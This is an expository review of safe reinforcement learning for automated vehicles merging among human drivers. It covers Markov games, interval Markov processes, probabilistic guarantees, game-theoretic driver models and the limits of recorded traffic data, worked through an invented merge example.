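# Safe reinforcement learning for automated vehicles among human drivers: Markov games, interval Markov processes and learned driver models

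## The problem and the models it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers apply it to automated vehicles because a trained program can handle traffic situations for which nobody wrote a rule. But trial and error gives no assurance about rare and dangerous outcomes, and the outcome of many manoeuvres depends on how a human driver responds. Safe reinforcement learning aims to train a driving program while keeping the probability of a dangerous outcome under a stated limit.

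### A merge in front of a human driver

An automated vehicle nears the end of a freeway on-ramp with its indicator on, and a human driver approaches in the lane it must enter. There is room to merge if she slows down, but if she holds her speed, merging may leave the two cars too close. The vehicle has to decide whether to merge before it knows what she will do.

One way to plan is to forecast the driver's behaviour and treat the forecast as fact. Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, tested this approach in a driving simulator. They described the driver on the main lane by a cooperation level, from 0 (she ignores the merging car) to 1 (she yields to it), and ran 500 trials of each planning method, half with a driver at level 0 and half with a driver at level 1. The planner that always assumed a cooperative driver led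 to hard braking in 0.4% of trials with a cooperative driver and 65.2% of trials with an uncooperative one. A planner that estimated the driver's cooperation level from her movements during the approach led to no hard braking with either driver.

A forecast can also fail by leaving out the automated car's influence on other drivers. In one scenario of *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), the gap is too small for the automated car until it angles its nose into the lane and the human yields. Of the prediction models compared, only the one in which the human reacts to the car predicted that the human would yield. According to *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019), a car that ignores other drivers' cooperativeness may never merge into dense traffic.

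The opposite approach is to assume that everyone nearby will do the worst thing possible. In *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020) calculated the gap a merging vehicle would then need to stay safe if the car ahead braked to a stop while the car behind accelerated for 2.5 seconds before its driver reacted. At the speeds recorded on the US-101 freeway during three 15-minute periods one morning, the safe gap was 94, 84 and 76 metres, while the observed gaps were 43, 36 and 27 metres. Even if the car behind does not accelerate, the required gap is between 41 and 52 metres, still more than the gap observed in each period, so a vehicle following this rule would stay on the ramp.

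Worst-case planning does not always perform badly. In the trials of Kruse and colleagues, the planner that always assumed an uncooperative driver also caused no hard braking, and it lost no time because the set-up let it accelerate into the gap ahead of her. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, agree that assuming the worst within a lane is impractical over longer horizons, so they plan around the set of all movements that the traffic rules allow. Their guarantee then depends on other drivers obeying the rules. Neither approach uses data on how often drivers in this situation actually yield, which would help in dense traffic.

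### The merge as a decision process

A small version of the merge, with invented numbers, is enough to define the models. Time advances in steps of one second. A *state* is everything the model records at one moment. This example has four states: the gap beside the vehicle is open; the vehicle has merged with at least the stated minimum separation; it has merged with less, which counts as a *conflict*; or the driver has passed and the vehicle is still on the ramp. An *action* is a choice available in a state. While the gap is open, the vehicle can go or wait, and the driver can yield or hold her speed.

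If the vehicle goes and the human driver yields, it merges safely. If it goes and she holds, there is a 4% chance of a conflict and a 96% chance of a safe merge. If it waits and she yields, the gap stays open for another second. If it waits and she holds, she passes.

These numbers rely on the *Markov property*, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the current actions. Whether the property holds depends on how the modeller chose the states. If a driver who has closed the gap once is less likely to yield the next time, the state has to record that she closed it. Kruse and colleagues use a much larger state, which includes the position, speed, acceleration and heading of three cars, plus the driver's cooperation level. The vehicle cannot observe the cooperation level, so their model is *partially observable*.

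A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a single decision maker. It consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, and a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. To turn the merge into an MDP, the modeller has to replace the driver's choice with fixed probabilities. Suppose the modeller estimates from recordings that she yields 80% of the time. Going then leads to a conflict with probability 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.8%, and waiting keeps the gap open with probability 80%.

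A *policy*, such as "go whenever the gap is open", is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Kruse and colleagues subtract points for departing from a target speed and for accelerating or braking, and a further 100 points whenever the two cars come within 15 metres of each other. Reinforcement learning uses experience from driving or simulation, instead of a known P, to search for a policy with a high expected total reward. A large penalty favours policies with fewer conflicts, but it sets no upper limit on the probability of a conflict. In their table of earlier methods and the guarantees each one gives, Wang and Althoff therefore class reward penalties as able to improve safety but not to guarantee it.

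A *Markov game*, or stochastic game, treats the driver as a second decision maker. The vehicle and the driver choose their actions simultaneously, and the next state depends on both: P(s′ | s, a, b), where a is the vehicle's action and b is the driver's. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) instead models the vehicle with an MDP and the surrounding traffic with a separate *Markov chain*, which has states and transition probabilities but no actions. The chain's next state depends only on its present state, so the modelled traffic cannot make room for a merging vehicle in response to its actions. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a partially observable stochastic game as the common framework for the 200 driver models it reviews. A Markov game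 does not itself specify how the driver chooses, so a further assumption is needed, for example that the driver follows a learned model, pursues her own goals or directly opposes the vehicle.

### Randomness in drivers and ignorance about them

The vehicle cannot predict with certainty whether a driver will yield, for two reasons. Drivers differ, and the same driver varies from day to day, so even if exactly 80% of drivers were known to yield, the next one might not. This randomness is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. The 80% is also an estimate from a limited set of recordings, and the true share might be 72% or 88%. This lack of knowledge is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and more recordings reduce only this kind.

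The model expresses the randomness with probabilities and the ignorance with intervals of probability. It puts the probability that she yields between 70% and 90%, for instance, instead of at exactly 80%. An *interval Markov decision process* (IMDP) is an MDP with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. In the example, the probability of a conflict after going now lies between 0.4% and 1.2%. Once the policy is fixed and no choices remain, the result is an *interval Markov chain*.

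To obtain a figure that holds throughout the interval, the analyst imagines an opponent, called *nature*, who picks the most harmful values the bounds allow. The best result that a policy can secure against nature is the *robust value*. Nature is a much weaker adversary than the worst-case driver of the previous calculation, because it can only make her as unhelpful as the recordings permit. The four ways of treating the driver give four different answers for the same manoeuvre:

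| Assumption about the driver | Conflict probability if the vehicle goes | Within a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| She will yield | 0% | Yes |
| She yields with probability 80% | 0.8% | Yes |
| She yields with probability between 70% and 90% | At most 1.2% | No |
| She will not yield | 4% | No |

The vehicle may not merge in either of the last two rows, but more data could change the result in only one of them. Merging stays within the 1% limit if the probability that the driver yields is at least 75%, so the vehicle could merge if further recordings raised the lower bound on that probability from 70% to 76%. The other row assumes that the driver never yields, and more recordings would not change that assumption.

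*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, by Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, provides some evidence that the choice matters with real people. They recorded several people in a car simulator, sometimes distracting them with phone calls and messages, and computed the probability that a driver would leave the road. The result was much lower when the model used single estimated probabilities than when it used intervals. They judged single estimates potentially too optimistic for assessing a threat and intervals possibly over-conservative, and they preferred a differently shaped set of probabilities that fell between the two. They compared the models' outputs only with each other, so the comparison does not show which was closest to how often those drivers really left the road.

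A Markov game can also have interval probabilities. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, define such an interval game by bounds on P(s′ | s, a, b). The bounds apply to what happens after both sides have acted, such as the 4% in the example, and leave the driver's own choice free. An interval on how often she yields enters only when a driver model replaces that free choice. He and Parker also require that every transition either be impossible or have a lower bound above zero. A modeller who has never seen drivers swerve in the recordings must therefore rule swerving out or give it some minimum probability.

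### What a probabilistic guarantee contains

These methods aim at guarantees such as "conflict probability at most 1%, with 95% confidence in the model". This example is incomplete, because a full guarantee includes an event, a time horizon, a bound on the probability, a confidence level and a list of assumptions.

The event needs a measurable definition. Traffic researchers use "conflict" for an event that would end in a crash unless somebody brakes or swerves, and Shetty and colleagues use an estimate of 1,490 conflicts per collision for left turns across oncoming traffic. Kruse and colleagues define the event as a separation under 15 metres. A 1% bound on conflicts is therefore very different from a 1% bound on crashes, and guarantees that define the event differently cannot be ranked by their percentages.

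The horizon is the period over which the event counts. He and Parker frame this as *bounded reachability*, meaning whether the system enters a given set of states within k steps. For the merge, the set is the conflict state and k might be five. The methods in Wang and Althoff's table offer guarantees ranging from a single time step to unlimited time. A known weakness of the short guarantees is that a vehicle can avoid collisions throughout its planning horizon but end it in a position from which a collision is unavoidable.

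The bound applies to one encounter, under one policy, from a stated starting state. With a bound of 1% per merge, a vehicle that merges ten times a day could have a conflict every ten days on average. The 1% figure only illustrates the arithmetic and is not a proposed level of acceptable risk.

The confidence concerns the intervals. Write P* for the true transition probabilities and 𝒫 for the set of all transition probabilities that the intervals allow. The guarantee then joins two statements:

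- Pr( P* lies in 𝒫 ) ≥ 0.95, where the chance comes from which drivers happened to be in the recordings;
- Pr( conflict within k steps ) ≤ 0.01 for every P in 𝒫, where the chance comes from what drivers do in the encounter.

The 1% limit on the risk of conflict applies to each merge separately, while the 95% applies once, when the researchers collect the data, and every later merge relies on the resulting intervals. If the intervals contain the true values, a thousand merges bring at most ten conflicts on average. If they don't, all thousand merges rely on a wrong model, and the 1% limit is no longer guaranteed. In the small example, the average could then reach forty, the figure for drivers who never yield.

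The only safe way to combine the two numbers is to count every encounter under a failed model as a conflict, which gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%. The 1% figure alone therefore leaves out most of the risk that the statement allows. Extra knowledge can lower the combined bound. In the example, the probability of a conflict never exceeds 4%, so the bound is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 1.2%.

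Papers use these percentages in different ways. Sadigh and colleagues take an estimate p and a "confidence level" CL, and compute an interval from CL × p to (2 − CL) × p. At a level of 95%, an estimate of 80% becomes 76% to 84%, whether it comes from twenty observations or twenty thousand. Raising the level narrows this interval but widens an ordinary statistical confidence interval, which has to be wider to contain the true value more often. He and Parker give the example of a drone that reaches its target with at least 95% probability whatever other aircraft do. There the 95% refers to the probability of reaching the target, in a game whose transition probabilities are treated as exactly known.

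The assumptions are the conditions that neither percentage covers. The merge example assumes, among other things, that the chosen states have the Markov property, that the sensors report the state correctly, and that the drivers on this ramp behave like the recorded drivers. If the recordings come from another city, or from before automated vehicles were common there, the 95% confidence in the intervals applies to drivers who may behave differently from those on this ramp.

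### Where the models come from, and the order of work

The Markov game is the oldest of these models. Shapley introduced it in *Stochastic Games* (1953) on the condition that play ends with probability 1, as *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* recalls, and this condition suits a traffic encounter well. Later work on uncertain probabilities at first considered a single decision maker. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994) allowed any set of probabilities that a finite number of linear inequalities can describe, and computed strategies with the best worst case. Givan, Leach and Dean narrowed this to upper and lower bounds in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (1997), and the journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents the result as an efficiently solvable special case. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the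 method to the probability of reaching a set of states, which is the form a conflict bound takes. An early driving application, the 2014 simulator study by Sadigh and colleagues, modelled a person driving alone, with no automated vehicle to control. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained a vehicle to turn left at an intersection without signals, among a human driver and a pedestrian, under a maximum acceptable risk. The interval games of He and Parker (2026) are a general verification method, tested on benchmark problems.

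Engineers first write the merge as a Markov game, fixing the states, the actions and the definition of a conflict. They then learn a driver model from recorded driving and express the uncertainty that remains either as a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the possible driver behaviours given the data, or as intervals. With intervals, an algorithm can compute the worst-case conflict probability of any given policy, and engineers can train a policy to earn a high reward within the limit. Some designs add a *shield*, which blocks actions whose computed risk is too high. Drivers may behave differently once automated vehicles begin to merge in front of them, and engineers cannot determine this from the recordings. Finally, they run the finished policy in traffic that they did not use to build it, count the conflicts, and compare the rate with the promised 1%.

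## Writing a traffic encounter as a Markov game

To write a traffic encounter as a Markov game, a modeller has to decide whose choices matter, what to record about them, how often they choose and when the encounter ends. Each decision leaves something out, and a guarantee computed from the model does not cover these omissions.

### Players, states and actions

A road user has to be a *player* if the automated vehicle's best action depends on what that person chooses. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, choose the players at a busy urban intersection by marking every point on the map where two lanes cross. For a turning vehicle, they include all vehicles on lanes that cross its own, plus the vehicle directly ahead of each. Pedestrians affect only the drivers' rewards, so a pedestrian in this model cannot decide to stop and let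 a car through. Li (2021), in *Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, chooses players by distance instead, so a driver at an intersection considers only vehicles within 30 metres. For a merge, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, fix the number of players at nine: the merging vehicle, four cars ahead of it in the target lane and four behind.

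The state has to contain everything that affects the next step, which is often more than position and speed. In Li's highway model, a lane change takes two seconds and the time step is one second, so a car spends one step midway between lanes. Its position and speed do not show whether it is moving left or right. Li also requires every lane change to be completed, so the model has the Markov property only if the state records which manoeuvre is under way. Li's intersection model includes each vehicle's planned path in the state and lets all drivers see it, whereas real drivers have to guess the path from a turn signal or from how a car slows down.

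Li gives highway drivers seven actions: keep going, speed up or slow down gently (2.5 m/s²), speed up or slow down hard (5 m/s²), or change lanes to the left or right. At intersections, drivers can choose from only four accelerations. Yan and Liu allow any acceleration up to 9.81 m/s² in either direction, but for cars in the target lane they count an action as feasible only if the *time to collision* (the distance between two cars divided by the speed at which they are closing) with the cars ahead and behind stays above three seconds. This restriction is reasonable for a vehicle being designed, but applying it to human drivers assumes that they never tailgate.

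Li's models and the model of Sarkar and Czarnecki all use a time step of one second. At Li's highway speeds of 62 to 98 km/h, a car covers 17 to 27 metres in one step. If a driver brakes 0.3 seconds after the vehicle starts to move over, the model must represent her as braking either at the same moment or a full second later.

Moves are sequential if one player sees the other's choice before making their own, and simultaneous if neither does, even if one moves slightly earlier. Sarkar and Czarnecki give an example of each. In a lane change, the automated vehicle merges or stays in its lane, and the human driver sees this before she speeds up or slows down. In a right turn on red, the vehicle chooses whether to turn and the crossing driver chooses whether to slow down, without either knowing what the other will do.

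Finally, the model must define when the encounter ends. Yan and Liu end it when two vehicles overlap or after 30 seconds, a horizon they chose to cover the longest merge in their recordings. Li allows 60 seconds at an intersection and counts a *deadlock* if no vehicles have collided but at least one has not got through. The encounter has to last long enough to include the consequences of the manoeuvre. If the model stops when a vehicle enters the lane, it leaves out any hard braking behind that vehicle a second later.

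These choices also determine the size of the model. Suppose each vehicle can be in one of 20 positions at one of 5 speeds, giving 100 states per vehicle, and can choose among Li's four accelerations. The joint state lists every vehicle's state, so each added vehicle multiplies the number of joint states by 100.

| Vehicles | Joint states | Joint actions in each state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 |
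| 2 | 10,000 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 64 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 256 |
| 9 | 10¹⁸ | 262,144 |

There are too many states to list when a model has 10¹⁸ of them, so models with many vehicles simplify. Li's highway driver observes her own lane and ten readings with three possible values each, such as whether the car ahead is close, at medium distance or far. On a three-lane road this gives 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 possible observations, however many cars are on the road. But different traffic situations can look identical to her, so Li has to treat her problem as partially observable. At intersections, Li splits the game into two-vehicle games. A driver scores each action against every nearby vehicle separately and keeps the lowest score for each action. This takes little computation, but it cannot represent a driver who brakes for one car because a third car has blocked her other way out.

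### The merge in numbers

From here on, the merge example from the start uses new numbers, which are also invented. As before, the vehicle goes or waits and the driver simultaneously yields or holds her speed, but now each chooses only once.

- If the vehicle goes and she yields, it merges safely.
- If the vehicle goes and she holds, it aborts the merge. The abort ends in a conflict with a probability *q*, which is only known to lie between 0.01 and 0.05.
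- If the vehicle waits, the encounter ends without a conflict, and the next car begins a new one.

The limit on the probability of a conflict is still 1% per encounter. In 200 comparable recorded encounters, 170 drivers yielded and 30 held their speed.

If the driver yields with probability *y*, going leads to a conflict with probability (1 − *y*) × *q*. At the worst value of *q*, 0.05, going stays within the limit only if *y* is at least 0.8. This is a small interval Markov game because *q* is known only to lie in an interval.

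The players choose only once because the recordings contain one yes or no per encounter. If the driver instead chose afresh every second, with an 85% chance of yielding each time, the probability that she yields throughout three seconds would fall to 0.85³, or about 61%, which contradicts the recordings.

### What the driver is assumed to do

Some assumptions about how the driver chooses involve her preferences, so the example also needs payoffs. Each cell below lists the vehicle's payoff first and the driver's second.

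| | Driver yields | Driver holds |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle goes | 1, −1 | −2, −3 |
| Vehicle waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Yielding costs the driver a little time whether or not the vehicle uses the gap. An aborted merge in front of her costs her more. With these payoffs, the assumptions about her lead to very different predictions:

| Assumption about the driver | Drivers who yield if the vehicle goes | Conflict probability at *q* = 0.05 | Within the 1% limit? |
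|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case opponent | 0% | 5% | No |
| Nash equilibrium | 100%, 67% or 0% | 0%, 1.7% or 5% | Only if all yield |
| Follower, with the vehicle leading | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Leader, with the vehicle following | 0% | 5% | No |
| Limited levels of reasoning | 60% | 2% | No |
| Learned fixed policy | 85% | 0.75% | Yes |

A *worst-case opponent* ignores her own payoffs and does whatever makes a conflict most likely, which here is always to hold. This assumption needs no data, and a policy that is safe against such a driver is safe against every driver the model allows. But the vehicle then never goes, although 170 of 200 drivers would have let it in. Shetty and colleagues found the same problem in real traffic when they computed worst-case gaps. A policy can still satisfy the limit by going at random in one encounter out of five, because its conflict probability is then 0.2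 × 0.05 = 0.01 per encounter, even though the risk is 5% whenever it goes. To rule this out, a designer has to state the limit for each decision to go.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing their own policy alone. The merge has three equilibria. In one the vehicle goes and the driver yields, and in another the vehicle waits and the driver holds. In the third, both choose at random. The vehicle goes a third of the time and the driver yields two thirds of the time, which leaves each indifferent between their two actions. Unlike the worst case, an equilibrium gives the driver her own goals and accounts for how each player influences the other. But the theory does not determine which of the three will occur, and the risk ranges from zero to five times the limit. The random equilibrium is also an odd description of human behavior. The driver's probability of yielding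 depends on the vehicle's payoffs and not on hers, so she would yield more often if the designers increased the vehicle's penalty for aborting, even though she has no way of knowing that penalty.

A further objection, from *EvoQRE* (2026), is that Nash equilibrium assumes players who maximise their expected payoff exactly, while human drivers misperceive, have limited attention and differ in how much risk they accept. *Quantal response equilibrium* instead assumes that players are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. A parameter λ sets how strongly they favour better actions. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach a Nash equilibrium. In the merge, yielding is worth 2 more to the driver than holding if she knows that the vehicle will go. In the common *logit* form she then yields with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2λ)), and λ ≈ 0.87 reproduces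 the recorded 85%. This match is not evidence for the model, since one free parameter can reproduce almost any single frequency. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) trains a neural network to set the degree of rationality from the interaction. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) instead explains the deviations from exact maximisation by proposing that a driver accepts any action that is safe enough by her own standard, even if a better one exists.

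Some evidence favours equilibrium with errors. Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models on recordings of 3,913 road users and 43,765 decisions at one intersection. The model that fitted best, in which drivers choose manoeuvres by a Nash equilibrium with quantal errors, did better than models built on limited levels of reasoning. The situation also significantly affected how well each model performed, so a λ fitted at one junction may not suit another.

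*Leader–follower* models, also called Stackelberg models, remove the ambiguity between equilibria by fixing who commits first. If the vehicle leads, it goes and the driver yields, but if the driver leads, she holds and the vehicle waits. Li assigns the lead using the rules of the road. At an intersection, priority goes to the vehicle nearer the entrance, then to the one on the right, then to the one going straight. Standard Stackelberg models assume that the follower sees the leader's decision and responds at once, and that the leader knows this. Li drops these assumptions because cars and drivers take time to respond. In Li's version, the follower prepares for the worst action the leader could take, and the leader predicts this caution and exploits it.

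The vehicle and the driver may still both act as followers, in which case both wait and the gap goes unused. Li's simulated cars also get stuck when they arrive at a four-way intersection together, because each yields to the car on its right. To break such deadlocks, the model lets a stopped car edge forward with a probability of 25% in each step. In 100 random trials with six cars at four-way intersections, 1% ended in a collision and 2% in a deadlock. With ten cars at five-way intersections, only 84% of trials succeeded. Most of the collisions happened when two cars edged forward at the same time. Li acknowledges that collisions and deadlocks are both more frequent than in real traffic, so the model is more useful for generating difficult test cases than for estimating a real conflict rate.

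Models with *limited levels of reasoning* start from a level-0 driver, who follows a simple rule without thinking about what others intend. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and responds best to that, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Suppose that at level 0 the driver holds her speed and the vehicle goes. A level-1 driver expects the vehicle to go, so she yields. A level-2 driver holds because she expects a level-1 vehicle, which waits because it expects her to hold. Li mixes 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, based on a behavioural experiment. In the merge, this mixture predicts that 60% of drivers yield. But the modeller chose the level-0 rule for convenience, and if the level-0 driver yields instead of holding, the same reasoning raises the prediction to 100%.

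These models are useful because they produce a variety of drivers, which can expose weaknesses that do not appear in uniform traffic. Li tested two existing driving policies in simulation. Neither violated its safety zone when all surrounding cars were at level 0, but both did so at significant rates in the mixed traffic. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds levels into a learned model of traffic, where each level takes the state and cost predicted by the level below as an additional input. These levels refine a forecast and need not correspond to anything a driver thinks.

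The remaining option is to learn the driver's policy from recordings and hold it fixed. Write π(b | s) for the learned probability that the driver takes action b in state s. Averaging over her actions gives

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b),

and the game becomes an MDP. With the recorded 85%, going leads to a conflict with probability between 0.15% and 0.75%, so the vehicle may go. No payoffs are necessary, and algorithms for a single agent apply. However, the margin is thin: 85% comes from only 200 encounters, and going breaks the limit if the true share is below 80%. Li adds that released datasets contain too few encounters among several vehicles, and that a model learned for one situation does not transfer easily to another. Yan and Liu object to holding the policy fixed at all, since other drivers are making decisions too and may change how they make them. A vehicle that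 goes more often than the cars in the recordings could change the 85% by doing so.

### Markov potential games

Yan and Liu prefer to keep all nine vehicles in the game as players and train them together. Such training may never converge, because the vehicles all learn at once and an improvement in one vehicle's policy can make another's less effective. Training does converge in a *potential game*. In such a game, whenever one player alone changes its action, a single function shared by all players, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

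The small merge is a potential game. Its potential is 0 if the vehicle goes and the driver yields, −2 if it goes and she holds, −1 if it waits and she yields, and 0 if it waits and she holds. If she switches from holding to yielding in front of a vehicle that goes, her payoff rises from −3 to −1 and the potential rises by the same amount, from −2 to 0. For each of the other three switches, the potential also changes by as much as the switching player's payoff. Players who take turns improving their own payoff therefore raise the potential with each switch until they reach one of the two equilibria without randomness. Both equilibria have potential 0, so the potential does not determine whether the vehicle ends up merging.

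In a *Markov potential game*, the same equality holds for expected total rewards over the whole encounter when one player changes policy. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) shows that a Markov game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game. It also proves that in a Markov potential game, players who each follow the gradient of their own reward, without coordination, converge to a Nash equilibrium. Because of this equality, each player's gradient is also the gradient of the potential with respect to that player's policy, so the separate updates together perform gradient ascent on the potential. When the ascent stops, no player can gain by changing policy alone, provided that every state keeps a positive probability of occurring.

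Yan and Liu describe how to design rewards that should produce such a game. A vehicle's reward may contain terms that depend only on its own state and action, such as keeping a desired speed or avoiding harsh acceleration. It may also contain terms shared by a pair of vehicles if both receive the same amount, such as an equal penalty for coming too close. The potential is then the sum of all the individual terms plus each shared term counted once. Yan and Liu also require that a vehicle's next state depend only on its own state and action. Ordinary vehicle dynamics satisfy this because a car's controls move only that car.

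The proof also assumes that the other vehicles' trajectories stay the same when one vehicle changes its action, which is true only if their policies ignore that vehicle. In the tests, every vehicle's policy receives the distance and relative speed of the cars directly ahead and behind. If the merging vehicle goes and the driver behind brakes in response, her comfort term falls. That loss enters the sum of everyone's terms but not the merging vehicle's own reward, so the two no longer change by the same amount. The proof therefore does not establish that the game has this potential when drivers react to each other, and those reactions are the reason to use a game. The conditions that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as typical are stricter about transitions. One requires them not to depend on the actions and the other requires them not to depend on the state, and a moving car satisfies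 neither. Training converged in Yan and Liu's experiments, but all nine vehicles shared a single neural network, and the convergence theorem does not cover that kind of policy.

The driving results do not depend on whether the proof holds. Yan and Liu ran the merging vehicle through 500 simulated scenarios, averaged the results over five training runs, and compared it with a vehicle trained alone among cars that follow a fixed car-following formula. Neither vehicle had a collision when the surrounding cars used the jointly trained policy or the formula. When the surrounding cars held a constant speed and did not react, the jointly trained vehicle collided in an average of 15.4 scenarios and the vehicle trained alone in 15.6. Joint training made the ride much smoother but barely reduced collisions with unresponsive cars. Both collision rates are about three times the 1% limit in the merge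 example, and that limit applies to conflicts, not collisions.

They also placed the vehicle in 100 merges from recorded traffic on the I-80 freeway. Neither the jointly trained vehicle nor the human drivers in the recordings had any collisions, while the vehicle trained alone collided in 3.6 of 100 merges. The jointly trained vehicle's smallest distance to another car averaged 11.5 metres, against 9.5 for the humans, who drove slightly faster. However, the surrounding cars repeated their recorded movements, so they could not respond when the vehicle behaved differently from the original driver. Also, a true collision rate of 3% would produce no collisions in 100 merges about one time in twenty, so the result does not show that the true rate is below 1%.

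### Drivers with a memory

All these models assume the Markov property. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) dispute this assumption for traffic. They argue that the automated vehicle's own motion has the Markov property, but that the next state also depends on other road users, whose behaviour may not have it. They mention partially observable models and stochastic games as possible remedies, but consider both problematic because other road users are so unpredictable.

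Their alternative is a training method that does not need the assumption. In *policy gradient* learning, the program drives a complete trajectory, adds up the reward R and adjusts the parameters θ of its policy in the direction

R × Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

This makes the actions on well-rewarded trajectories more likely. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the probability of each traffic response. Only the policy's probabilities contain θ, so the traffic probabilities drop out of the gradient, even if each response depends on the whole encounter so far. Imitation learning also works without the Markov property, but methods that estimate the long-term value of a state or learn transition probabilities need it.

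The objection therefore matters more for a guarantee than for training. Policy gradient learning can improve a policy without a model of the driver, but it does not produce an upper bound on the probability of a conflict. It also works poorly when accidents are rare. If accidents happen with probability *p*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the penalty for one must be much larger than 1/*p* to influence the policy, and that the variance of the total reward then also exceeds 1/*p*. If accidents happened once in a million trajectories, the gradient estimates would be too noisy to learn from. They therefore use learning only to choose which manoeuvres the vehicle should attempt, and leave safety to a separate trajectory planner with fixed constraints.

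Computing a bound requires the Markov property, so the modeller has to make that assumption more accurate by enlarging the state. If the driver's choice depends on the last three steps, a state that contains those steps restores the property. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for something similar on the vehicle's side, with states that include motion from earlier camera frames and policies that use the previous state as well as the current one. A cause that never shows in the driver's movements, such as a phone call, instead needs a hidden variable, which the vehicle has to estimate.

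Suppose that in 40 of the 200 recorded encounters the driver had already closed the gap once, and that only 22 of those 40 drivers yielded. Of the other 160, 148 yielded. The total number who yielded is still 170, but going now carries a conflict probability of up to 0.45 × 0.05 = 2.25% if the driver has closed the gap once, and up to 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.375% if she has not. A policy based on the overall 85% would go in both cases. With the larger state, which records whether she has closed the gap, the vehicle can wait if she has and go if she has not.

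The larger state also leaves less data for each estimate, with only 40 encounters instead of 200 for drivers who had closed the gap. Every further detail divides the recordings again, and a state that contained the complete history would never occur twice, so the probability of yielding could not be estimated. Before adding more history to the state, modellers can use the recordings to check whether it is needed. The state is too small if earlier behaviour still helps to predict whether a driver yields once the current state is known.

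## Learning how drivers behave from recorded driving

In the merge example, 170 of 200 recorded drivers yielded, so the learned driver policy is a single number, an 85% probability of yielding. A usable driver model has to supply such a probability for every situation the vehicle may meet, including situations that never occur in the recordings. Methods for learning such a model differ in how they estimate behavior in the unrecorded situations and in the information they provide to a planner.

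### What the recordings leave out

Most driver models come from *naturalistic* data, which are recordings of ordinary traffic. Shetty and colleagues measured their gaps in the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) data from the US-101 freeway, which cover 45 minutes of driving on about 640 metres of road. The highD data come from drones above six sites on German motorways. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) prefer such recordings in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, because drivers who know they are being recorded may drive differently.

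A large dataset can still contain little of what a modeller needs. Only 3 of the 60 recordings in the highD dataset include a merging lane. The recorded stretches average 416 metres and vehicles stay in view for an average of 14 seconds, so the data omit anything a driver did earlier, such as closing a gap further back.

Near-collisions are even rarer. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) replayed 82,198 ten-second segments that Waymo's vehicles had recorded in San Francisco. The vehicle's outline touched another object's in about 41 of them (0.05%). To train a program that recognises difficult scenes, the researchers had to simulate dangerous situations. They let a simulated planner drive in recorded scenes and asked people to mark the realistic collisions and close calls, which produced 5,600 examples.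 These examples show how a simulated car gets into trouble, but not how a human driver reacts in the last second before a crash. In the merge example, the probability *q* that an aborted merge ends in a conflict depends on that reaction. Even if all 30 drivers who held their speed had faced a vehicle that went, a *q* between 1% and 5% would have produced only 0.3 to 1.5 conflicts on average.

The recordings also provide little evidence of how people would respond to a new automated vehicle. The NGSIM drivers were responding to other human drivers. Waymo's recordings show people driving near an automated car, but drivers may react differently to a car with a new policy.

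Researchers can stage rare encounters in a simulator and repeat them, as Sadigh and colleagues did with distracted drivers. But the participants are in no danger, and Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planning for Autonomous Driving via Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Action Policies* that they may not behave as they would if the risk were real. Siebinga and colleagues add that the simple top-down simulations common in this research resemble a video game, without the sensation of motion or of another car looming up.

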